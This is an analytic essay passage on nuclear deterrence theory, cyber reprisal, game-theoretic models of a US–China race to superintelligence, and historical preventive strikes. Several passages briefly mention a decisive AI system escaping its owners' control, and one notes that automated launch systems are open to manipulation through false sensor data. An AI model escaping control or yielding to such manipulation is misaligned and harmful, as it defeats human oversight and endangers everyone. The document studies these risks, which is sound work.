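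David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, accepted Kavka's logic but denied that it described real nuclear deterrence. After a large attack, a president would know little except that there had been many explosions. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's unfired missiles or stop the war, or it might accomplish nothing, and no one could be sure which. Leaders could therefore sincerely intend to retaliate if it seemed likely to do some good, and not otherwise. Lewis thought this intention was frightening enough to deter an attack. This is also a good answer to the strategist's worry about credibility, but Lewis was writing about a country with a very large arsenal. The attacker would know that a successful disarming strike had left the victim with fewer weapons with which to do any good.

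David Gauthier took the opposite course in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), arguing that retaliation itself could be rational. To continue the earlier example, suppose a state that does not intend to retaliate has a 50 per cent chance of suffering an attack that costs 60, an expected loss of 30. If it does intend to retaliate, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the loss from an attack rises to 100, so the expected loss is only 5. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs an argument that, with these numbers, runs as follows:

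1. It is rational to do what best serves one's aims.
2. Forming the intention to retaliate does so, because it cuts the expected loss from 30 to 5.
3. Nobody can rationally intend an act that it would be irrational to carry out.
4. Retaliation must therefore be rational, provided that the attack comes in the circumstances the state had foreseen, even though it now means losing 100 instead of 60.

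Mark Vorobej reversed the argument. Once the attack has happened, the most useful disposition is one against retaliating, so retaliation is irrational. By the third step, intending to retaliate is irrational too. Gauthier could answer that the state had already allowed for the chance that deterrence would fail when it formed the intention. But MacIntosh points out that deterrence was still possible at that point and no longer is after the attack.

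Lewis rejected the third step because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, and one can be right while the other is wrong. Parfit (2001) similarly held that it could be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. MacIntosh thinks that both the intention and the retaliation are rational, but for a different reason: the situation gives the state grounds to change its preferences.

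In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up the original defence. When a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was a mistake, and carrying it out only adds to the loss. Gauthier still thought that a threat could be rational as part of a general policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money in one price war and still be better off than without the policy. If a policy prevents ten intrusions that would each have done 5 units of damage, and enforcing one failed threat loses 8, the policy still gains 42. Gauthier called a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring disaster on the agent. No policy can make up for that loss, so a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat. If this is right, a state can sincerely threaten small reprisals but not ones ruinous to itself, however much it would gain if the enemy believed them.

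### Making the threat believable

Schelling's best-known remedy, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, is the threat that leaves something to chance. A state does something that might lead to a war whether or not anyone decides to start one, rather than threatening to start one deliberately. For example, it can send troops into the path of an advance or put forces on alert in a way that makes accidents more likely.

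Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war, and a disputed territory is worth 50 to the defender and 20 to the attacker. The defender would not choose certain war to keep the territory. But it might accept a crisis with a 3 per cent chance of war, where each side's expected loss is 30. The attacker would face that expected loss for a gain of only 20, so it should leave the territory alone.

The threat works only because it carries a real risk of war. If deterrence fails and ten such crises occur, the chance of at least one war is about 26 per cent. The method also works best when the stakes are modest, because an attacker who stood to gain 400 would accept any risk below 40 per cent, and a disarming strike might leave the victim with few forces that could get out of control.

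Some writers think states need no explicit threat because the mere existence of large arsenals is frightening enough. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, concludes that this "existential deterrence" is the only theory under which nuclear threats are even partly rational. But the theory assumes that the arsenal would survive a first strike.

Reputation can also make a threat of reprisal credible. A state that has punished earlier attacks would damage its reputation by letting the next one pass, so it has a reason to retaliate even when the immediate dispute does not justify it. It may also end up fighting over trivial matters for the same reason. But reputation is valuable only if there will be future disputes. Gauthier imagines a farmer who is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and so no longer cares what the neighbours think of a broken assurance.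 A state that has just lost the contest permanently is in much the same position because it has no later rivals to impress.

If the attacker doubts that the victim's leaders would retaliate, the leaders can give the decision to someone else. Kavka mentions people known to be eager to punish the offence. Militaries delegate for a more ordinary reason, which is that an attack might kill the leaders or cut them off. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the host, Jordan Schneider, asks how far down the authority to launch should go, perhaps to a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany. Each additional person who can launch makes a disarming strike on the command system less useful, but also increases the risk that someone will start a war by mistake or without authority.

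Leaders can also decide in advance whether to retaliate. Every British prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. An enemy cannot know whether the orders are to retaliate, so even a prime minister who could never order retaliation can still deter an attack.

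But whoever writes a letter has to decide without knowing anything about the attack, and it may be impossible to countermand the letter later. The crew must also judge whether the government has been destroyed, and a cyberattack that silenced British communications for long enough could make it look that way.

The most extreme commitment takes the decision away from people. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, compared ordinary deterrence with a machine that would launch missiles automatically after a nuclear attack. Because nobody could have a change of heart, the machine makes an attack less likely, but it also makes retaliation more likely if an attack does come. Dworkin, who opposed both using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them, observed that anyone who accepts Kavka's reasoning should in principle be willing to build the machine.

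The Soviet Union built something close to it. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the Perimeter system could bypass the normal chain of command and pass launch authority downward if a nuclear strike cut off the leadership. The system is only partly automatic, and Russia reportedly still maintains it. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it can have done little to deter the United States. It may have done more to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait out an ambiguous warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died. North Korea, by contrast, announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command would lead to an automatic strike. Some American analysts have proposed a similar, AI-enabled system for the United States.

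The main drawback of automated launch is the risk of accidental war. If automation cut the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent but added a 1 per cent chance of a false launch, the total chance of nuclear war would rise to about 1.2 per cent. Nobody can measure these probabilities in advance, and an enemy or a third party might deliberately raise the chance of a false launch by feeding false data to the sensors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that frontier AI systems are vulnerable to such manipulation, and that automated launch may still appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

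Some governments have set limits on automation. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, recounts in the ChinaTalk interview that the United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year, and the American and Chinese presidents issued a simpler joint statement in 2024. A human in the loop can stop a false launch but can also decide not to retaliate, which brings back the doubt about whether a state would carry out its threat.

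### When a proportionate reply deters

Proportionate reprisal avoids much of this difficulty because the retaliating state gives up little by carrying it out. A state whose port has been shut down by hackers might lose 2 units by shutting down one of the attacker's ports and gain 5 from discouraging the next attack. Its threat is believable without a machine or sealed letter. But the reprisal must also harm the attacker more than the attack benefited it.

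The inequality from the first section shows when the threat of reprisal deters an attack. Suppose the attacker expects 0 from holding back. Hacking the port would gain it 10, with an 80 per cent chance of success and a cost of 1, so the attack is worth 7 before any reprisal. The victim suffers harm of 12 and can inflict the same amount in return. A decisive attack would gain the attacker 1,000, with a 50 per cent chance of success and a cost of 50, so it is worth 450 before any reprisal.

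| Case | Value before reprisal | Chance of reprisal | Damage from reprisal | Value after reprisal | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack, known attacker | 7 | 0.9 | 12 | −3.8 | Yes |
| Small attack, doubtful attacker | 7 | 0.5 | 12 | +1 | No |
| Decisive attack, victim can reply in full | 450 | 0.9 | 1,000 | −450 | Yes |
| Decisive attack, reply matches only the visible damage | 450 | 0.9 | 200 | +270 | No |
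| Decisive attack, victim has no equivalent capability | 450 | 0.9 | 100 | +360 | No |
| Decisive attack, most means of reply destroyed | 450 | 0.1 | 1,000 | +350 | No |

The third case shows that proportion is not in itself a weakness. Even a decisive attack would not be worthwhile if the victim could inflict a loss of 1,000 and the attacker thought this at least 45 per cent likely. But the victim would need a second-strike capability, and a reply on that scale would take substantial resources and might not happen.

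In the fourth case, the reply matches the harm to the victim rather than the gain to the attacker. A cyberattack that disables a command network for a week might do damage worth 200 but win the war in that week, so the prospect of suffering another 200 of damage in return would not deter the attacker. Small attacks can also be hard to deter if the attacker expects to do badly by waiting. Attacking in the first case is worth −3.8 to the attacker, which would deter a state that expects 0 from peace but not one that expects −5 because it is falling behind.

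The second case shows that doubt about the attacker's identity can be enough to make deterrence fail, even against a small attack. *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) quotes William Lynn, a former American deputy defence secretary, who said that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. With the numbers in the table, a port attack is worthwhile for an attacker who puts the chance of reprisal below about 58 per cent.

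One aggressive state can also make it safer for others to attack. Suppose a victim knows that one rival attacks it six times a year and two others attack it twice a year each. Without other evidence, it will put the chance that the first rival carried out any given attack at 60 per cent, and the chance for each of the others at 20 per cent. If the first rival increases its attacks to eighteen a year, its figure rises to about 82 per cent and the figure for each of the others falls to about 9 per cent. The other two then have less reason to fear reprisal and may attack more often. Waiting for better evidence helps, but a reprisal that comes months later may do little against an attack that took effect in a day.

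A victim who lacks an equivalent capability can reply in another domain. A state with no offensive cyber force can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats or fire missiles. American policy allows for this. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) quote the defence authorisation act for 2019, which calls on the United States to use "all instruments of national power" to deter and respond to cyberattacks. Replying in another domain can also let a state avoid revealing a secret cyber weapon, which may stop working once the target has seen it. But bombing a building in answer to a computer intrusion introduces armed force that the attacker did not use. It is more likely to bring a military response than a cyber reply would be, so the attacker may doubt that the victim will do it.

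The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as proportionate, and there is no standard way to compare a blackout with an air strike. International law has more than one test: countermeasures short of force must be commensurate with the injury suffered, while force in self-defence must be proportionate to what is needed to stop the attack. A large reply to a small attack might satisfy the second test and fail the first.

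Even honest governments will tend to feel their own losses more than their rival's. If each counts harm to itself as 20 per cent greater than the other side does, and each tries to match exactly what it has suffered, a blow of 10 brings a reply of 12, then 14.4, and the fourth reply is more than twice the size of the first blow. The two sides could disagree much more about the harm done by an attack on an AI project. If sabotage delays a project by three months, its owner might lose only some computing time, or it might lose the lead in a race that it believes will settle everything. The saboteur would expect a reply in proportion to the lost computing time, while the owner might be preparing one in proportion to the lost lead.

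## Formal models of a race for decisive AI

Schelling and Ellsberg studied states that already had their weapons. Researchers who model the AI race start earlier, when two states, usually the United States and China, must decide whether to hurry towards AGI or superintelligence or to hold back. Their models are simple but lead to opposite conclusions. In some, rational states race however dangerous the technology is, while in others each state would rather stop. This is mainly because the modellers make different assumptions about what the loser gets, who suffers if the technology goes wrong, and what a rival does when a state holds back.

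### When accelerating is the best choice

The basic model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), has two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

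A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does when

*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

The left side is what a country gains from improving its chance of being first. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, it is 20. If *c* is 10, each country gets 60 when both hold back and 50 when both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had.

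If *c* is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, so it prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. But mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, and would be even if *c* were 1,000. Once its rival has accelerated, a country loses *c* whatever it does, and holding back only reduces its chance of being first.

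This assumes that one accelerating country creates as much risk as two. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added a further loss of more than 20, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that could change the game.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each, so countries can respond to what their rivals did before. Suppose both agree to hold back, and each will accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. A country that cheats has a better chance of being first for only one round, because its rival then matches it, but the extra risk remains. With *c* at 10 and the same earnings at either pace in the meantime, cheating raises a country's expected payoff by 20 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round, and lowers it by 10.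 Restraint can therefore last if that chance is below 50 per cent, even though the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. It is harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is close, and impossible if they cannot detect cheating.

### A race with sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models states that can interfere with each other's progress. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the single-round game both states choose sabotage. For example, each state might gain 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage, while if only one sabotages, it gains 5 and the other gains 1. Each state then gains more by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

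Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. A wonder weapon raises both the reward for setting back a cooperative rival and the penalty for cooperating alone. If preemptive strikes are possible, a state that waits may lose its chance to respond.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, repeated rounds can support restraint. But repetition helps only if states expect to be able to punish cheating in later rounds. A state that expects to win decisively in the current round has little reason to fear later punishment.

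Shared risks have the opposite effect. Root finds that the accumulating dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, if any sabotage exposed both states to an extra expected loss of 2, a lone saboteur would get 3 instead of 5, less than the 4 from cooperating. Mutual sabotage would still be an equilibrium, as mutual acceleration was before.

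All this assumes that effective sabotage is possible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the same assumption in proposing MAIM, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes that either the United States or China could carry out such sabotage without using nuclear weapons.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

It seems natural that a large enough danger would make states cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not if everyone bears the catastrophe equally. In this model, two states are close to being able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and brings the deployer a prize *V*, while the rival gets nothing. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

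- Deploying first: *πV − (1 − π)D − I*
- Waiting while the rival deploys: *−(1 − π)D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. A state deploys when *V* exceeds *I/π*, however large *D* is.

With *I* = 1, *D* = 100, *π* = 0.9 and a prize of 5, deploying has an expected value of −6.5 and waiting −10. A state would therefore deploy even though it expects a loss. If neither state deployed, both would get zero and be better off. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from about 1.1 to 12.2. A larger catastrophe widens it, and if *D* is 1,000, the upper end rises to about 112.

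Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where *π* is the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can reply. A state that waits gets zero because its rival, fearing retaliation, doesn't strike. The prize must then exceed

*V\* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π*

This formula still includes the catastrophe, so a worse war requires a larger prize. The table keeps *I* at 1 and *D* at 100. Its last column gives the prize at which deploying AGI would benefit the two states combined, counting the catastrophe once for each state.

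| *π* | Prize that triggers AGI deployment | Prize that triggers a nuclear first strike | Prize that justifies AGI deployment for both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

At *π* = 0.5, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than the catastrophe, but at *π* = 0.99 a prize of just over 2 is enough. The deterrent effect of a terrible war therefore depends on the first strike having a reasonable chance of failing. AI that made a disarming strike nearly certain to succeed would remove most of that effect.

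The nuclear formula is also the condition for deploying AGI when a state expects its rival to wait. The contrast between the two cases thus comes from the assumption about the rival and owes nothing to the technology. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if a state waits. The prize needed for deployment becomes

*(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π*

With *π* at 0.9, this is 1.1 if the rival is certain to deploy, about 6.7 if the chance is 50 per cent, and 12.2 if the rival is certain to wait. The catastrophe cancels out completely only when *r* is 1.

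Tan accepts that the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose a pace before the race begins, whereas those in Tan's model are already racing and expect each other to continue. In both models, the prospect of harm to both states cannot restrain one that thinks its rival will cause that harm anyway.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to deploy. If it thinks its own system has a 0.9 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.8 chance, deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 10. With *I* at 1, it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The premium grows with *D*, so the states most worried about catastrophe may be the quickest to deploy, and both states will hurry to deploy if each thinks it is the safer one.

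For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would stop the race. It would raise estimates of *D*, but *D* either cancels out of the decision or increases the saviour premium. Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to lead to new rules. A disaster could also persuade each government that the other had become more cautious, which would lower *r* and bring *D* back into the decision.

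### Liability and prize-sharing

One of Tan's remedies is to make the deploying state bear a cost that its rival does not. Before deployment, a developer would put money in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The developer has to pay before any disaster because there might be no one left to collect afterwards.

If the expected penalty is *(1 − π)* times the deposit, as in Tan's formula, a deposit of 50 raises the deployment threshold from 1.1 to about 6.7 at *π* = 0.9. A deposit of 200, twice *D*, raises it to 23.3, the level that is best for the two states together. The proposed rule is stricter than the formula because a developer that deployed without a certificate would lose the deposit even if the system turned out to be safe. Tan concedes that no state or company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe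 and considers deposits more practical for limited disasters. In a race between states, it is also unclear who would hold the money.

Prize-sharing makes losing less costly. If the second state receives a share *S* of the benefits of a safe system, the deployment threshold becomes *I/((1 − 2S)π)*, which rises without limit as the share approaches half. The share needed to bring the threshold up to the level that serves both states is

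*S\* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)*

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, this share is about 50 per cent at *π* = 0.5, 48 per cent at 0.9 and 33 per cent at 0.99. Smaller shares have little effect. At *π* = 0.9, giving the loser 10 per cent raises the threshold only from 1.1 to 1.4, and giving it 40 per cent raises it to 5.6. The states would have to agree to a nearly equal division, and they would again face the commitment problem, because a winner with a decisive capability would have little reason to honour the agreement.

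Tan thinks verification would help early in the race, when inspectors could confirm that the rival was years from being able to deploy. Near the end it might do harm, because a state that learned it was about to lose could rush to deploy an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine verification with prize-sharing.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same assumptions as those who want the United States to race. Superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states know this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing dangerous in three ways:

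1. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
2. A system able to defeat every other military would be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. It would also probably have to improve very quickly to gain such a lead, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
3. The few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign ones.

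Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other will and to race if the other won't. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a smaller animal alone. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will is greater than one in nine, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

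The trust a state needs before holding back depends on the payoffs. In Abraham and colleagues' game, it is *(0.5 − x)(A − B)/c*. In the example with *c* = 30, that is 20/30, or about 67 per cent. With *c* = 200 it is 10 per cent. With *c* = 10 the formula gives 200 per cent, so no amount of trust is enough and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma therefore lie on a single scale of required trust, and a state in a stag hunt can still have good reason to race if it trusts its rival too little.

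Tan's suicide region is also a stag hunt. In the earlier example with a prize of 5, deploying was worth −6.5, while waiting was worth −10 if the rival deployed and zero if it also waited. A state therefore does better to wait unless it puts the chance of its rival deploying above 65 per cent. Katzke and Futerman show what a modest amount of trust could achieve, whereas Tan's result describes a race without any.

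The popular version of this dispute is about how likely disaster must be before an agreement makes sense. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that states can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas making AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, replies that this figure is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 10 per cent chance of doom, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 per cent.

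The essay adds that these thresholds do not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, since a state cannot lose to a rival that is holding back. But the fear of losing still affects how much a state must trust its rival. With a 20 per cent chance of doom, and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a state would need to be about 44 per cent confident that its rival will hold back if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 62 per cent confident if losing is three times as bad. At the essay's threshold, a 10 per cent chance of doom, it would need to be certain, so reaching the threshold makes an agreement possible but does not make one likely.

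### When a pause serves each state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by assuming that a cautious state can still win. Each of two states either races or pauses to make its system safe. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, its system has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. A winner whose system stays under control gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything. If the system escapes control, both states lose *C*.

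With equally capable states and low uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least about 1.6. If *C* is at least about 8.9, it prefers to pause even when its rival races. Pausing then reduces its chance of winning from 50 to about 18 per cent, but also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. The catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model, but not here, because in Tan's model the waiting state gives up the prize without making anyone safer.

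The two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser gets 30 per cent of the benefit of winning. When one state is ahead, the two states can choose differently. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both made the same choice, and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up.

In this model, a "pause" still ends with one state building a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. A real moratorium, as in the paper's title, might end with neither state building one, and nobody can guarantee that a system built afterwards would be completely safe. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. As evidence that they may change their minds, the paper cites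 surveys, open letters, summits and new safety institutes. These indicate growing concern but are weak evidence of how governments would value a decisive lead.

### Testing the assumptions

In all these models, racing is more attractive when the second state gets less. In Abraham and colleagues' example, raising *B* from 20 to 60 halves the gain from accelerating, leaving it equal to a *c* of 10. They also note that a country might do better by coming second and benefiting from the leader's efforts, which would change the game altogether. Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing requires AGI to bring dominance in every field before anyone else can copy it. Katzke and Futerman think gradual progress would instead let other states keep up. But they accept the assumption of a decisive advantage for the sake of argument, so their case for restraint partly concerns the worst version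 of the race.

The assumption that the rival will deploy anyway matters even more, and it can be self-fulfilling. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally disastrous, a government concerned with survival will build it. If the chance of China building it fell below 10 per cent, the same government would hold back. China might make the same calculation about the United States, and each country's estimate would then give the other a reason to race.

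Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the online essay, considers any agreement unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which states could monitor by satellite and other national means. They concede that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. In either case, a rival could hide more of its work and *r* would be harder to estimate.

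Tan's model of the AI race leaves out nuclear retaliation because it assumes that the winner dominates its rival completely. Retaliation would fall on the winner in particular, so unlike an AI catastrophe it would not cancel out. If the losing state could still do damage of 100 and the winner put the chance of this at 10 per cent, the deployment threshold at *π* = 0.9 would rise from 1.1 to 11.1, provided that retaliating did the loser no further harm. A surviving arsenal would therefore discourage deployment as a very large liability deposit would, without needing a court to enforce it.

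Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, or then disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. If they are right, these models overstate the value of winning, and some of the harm, such as a preventive war, would come before anyone had won.

### The limits of the models

The models are most useful for disproving general claims, such as that self-interest always requires a state to race or that a sufficiently terrible danger always restrains one. They cannot establish whether self-interest favors racing or restraint for the United States and China, because nobody can measure the main quantities. For example, the formulas in Roussel and colleagues' model include a term for uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes to build it. No experiment could determine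 whether that term should be 0.1 or 0.2, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the cost at which a state would pause while its rival races from about 8.9 to 2.2.

Most of the models also treat acquiring a decisive AI system and using it as the same event. The winner receives its prize as soon as it has the system, so no state can acquire the capability and leave it unused. This assumption may be reasonable if the main danger is losing control, since a system could escape as soon as someone turned it on. It is less reasonable for an AI-designed weapon, which a government could keep in reserve as it does a missile. A model of that situation would need separate decisions to build and to attack, with a chance for the rival to respond in between.

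Assuming only two players is also a simplification. Tan expects the catastrophe to cancel out among any number of racers, while Roussel and colleagues expect more states to leave less room for a moratorium. Treating each government as a single decision-maker is another simplification, since elections or rivalries between agencies may matter more to the people in charge than the national payoff.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits. If instead one government in their game puts *c* at 30 and the other puts it at 10, the government with the lower estimate accelerates whatever its rival does. The other would have preferred mutual restraint, but it accelerates too if it knows its rival's estimate.

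## Historical cases of monopoly, reprisal and preventive attack

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could acquire the capability first and decide separately whether to use it, a choice that most of the formal models leave out. It dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, when Japan was already close to defeat and could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Over the next four years it knew the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but did not attack.

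### The American monopoly

The American arsenal was smaller than most people supposed. According to official figures released decades later, the United States had 2 weapons at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The historian David Alan Rosenberg writes that the bombs of 1948 were stored unassembled, that a team of 39 needed more than two days to put one together, and that only about thirty bombers could carry them.

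In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of an American atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect surrender, and it thought the Soviet army would still be able to advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. The American atomic monopoly was not a decisive capability, because the Soviet Union could still have done enormous harm to America's allies.

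Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would stop any country it did not fully trust from making atomic weapons, by force if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the head of the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. The Air Force suspended him, and President Harry Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

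Historians explain the restraint in several ways. The stockpile was too small to win a war quickly. The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. Many American leaders also thought that an unprovoked attack would be wrong, or that the public and the allies would never accept one.

By 1953 the American stockpile had passed a thousand weapons, and the Soviet Union still had few ways of reaching American cities, yet President Dwight Eisenhower's government also rejected preventive war. A shortage of bombs therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the earlier restraint. But the Soviet Union could by then have used its own bombs on Europe, so the later restraint does not prove that moral objections were decisive.

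The monopoly did not give the United States much power to coerce. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when it had no atomic bombs and the Americans had about fifty. The United States supplied the city by air and did not try to force its way in.

American leaders also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949, intelligence analysts still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. Aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive traces of the explosion, but the Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence notes that some senior officials refused to believe the monopoly was over until they saw further evidence. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of the paper filters for AI. A government that wanted to attack just before its rival crossed the threshold might not know when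 to do so.

### When states attack weapons programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found this was more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violence, nearly three times its standard error. They did not test whether it holds under other versions of the model.

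All three conditions fit the United States and China fairly well, but their last direct war ended in 1953. China also has nuclear weapons, so it falls outside the dataset.

A more surprising finding was that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to hold attackers back. Some individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and that officials feared the world would condemn India. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because of the likely "severe blowback", and Israel then bombed the reactor. One explanation is that the dataset counts plans that governments considered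 and dropped, along with actual strikes. Fear of the consequences may stop some governments from ordering an attack even if it does little to stop them from planning one.

Attackers also prefer targets with a single vulnerable point. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility. Fuhrmann contrasts them with Iran, which already had at least half a dozen important sites.

Fuhrmann and Kreps compared 16 attacks on nuclear programs between 1942 and 2007 and found that the peacetime ones caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi facilities survived because the United States did not know they existed. The most effective attacks came long before the target was close to building a bomb, which is when they are hardest to justify under international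 law.

### China in 1964

The American debate over China's nuclear programme is the nearest precedent for a leading state deciding whether to stop a rival from catching up. John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and seriously considered force. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy ask Nikita Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union might help stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

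State Department planners concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of a strike, and that even a successful strike might delay the bomb by only four or five years. That September, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather accept a Chinese test than launch an unprovoked attack, though they would reconsider if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its bomb on October 16.

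The intelligence was also poor. Analysts expected China to use plutonium and thought it was unlikely to test a bomb before the end of the year. The first bomb used enriched uranium from a different plant, so an attack on the suspected plutonium site would not have destroyed its material.

The planners were right that the United States could live with a nuclear-armed China. They thought so because they expected China to have a small, vulnerable arsenal for many years. A government that expected its rival's next AI system to be decisive could not reassure itself in the same way.

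### Osirak and the programme that followed

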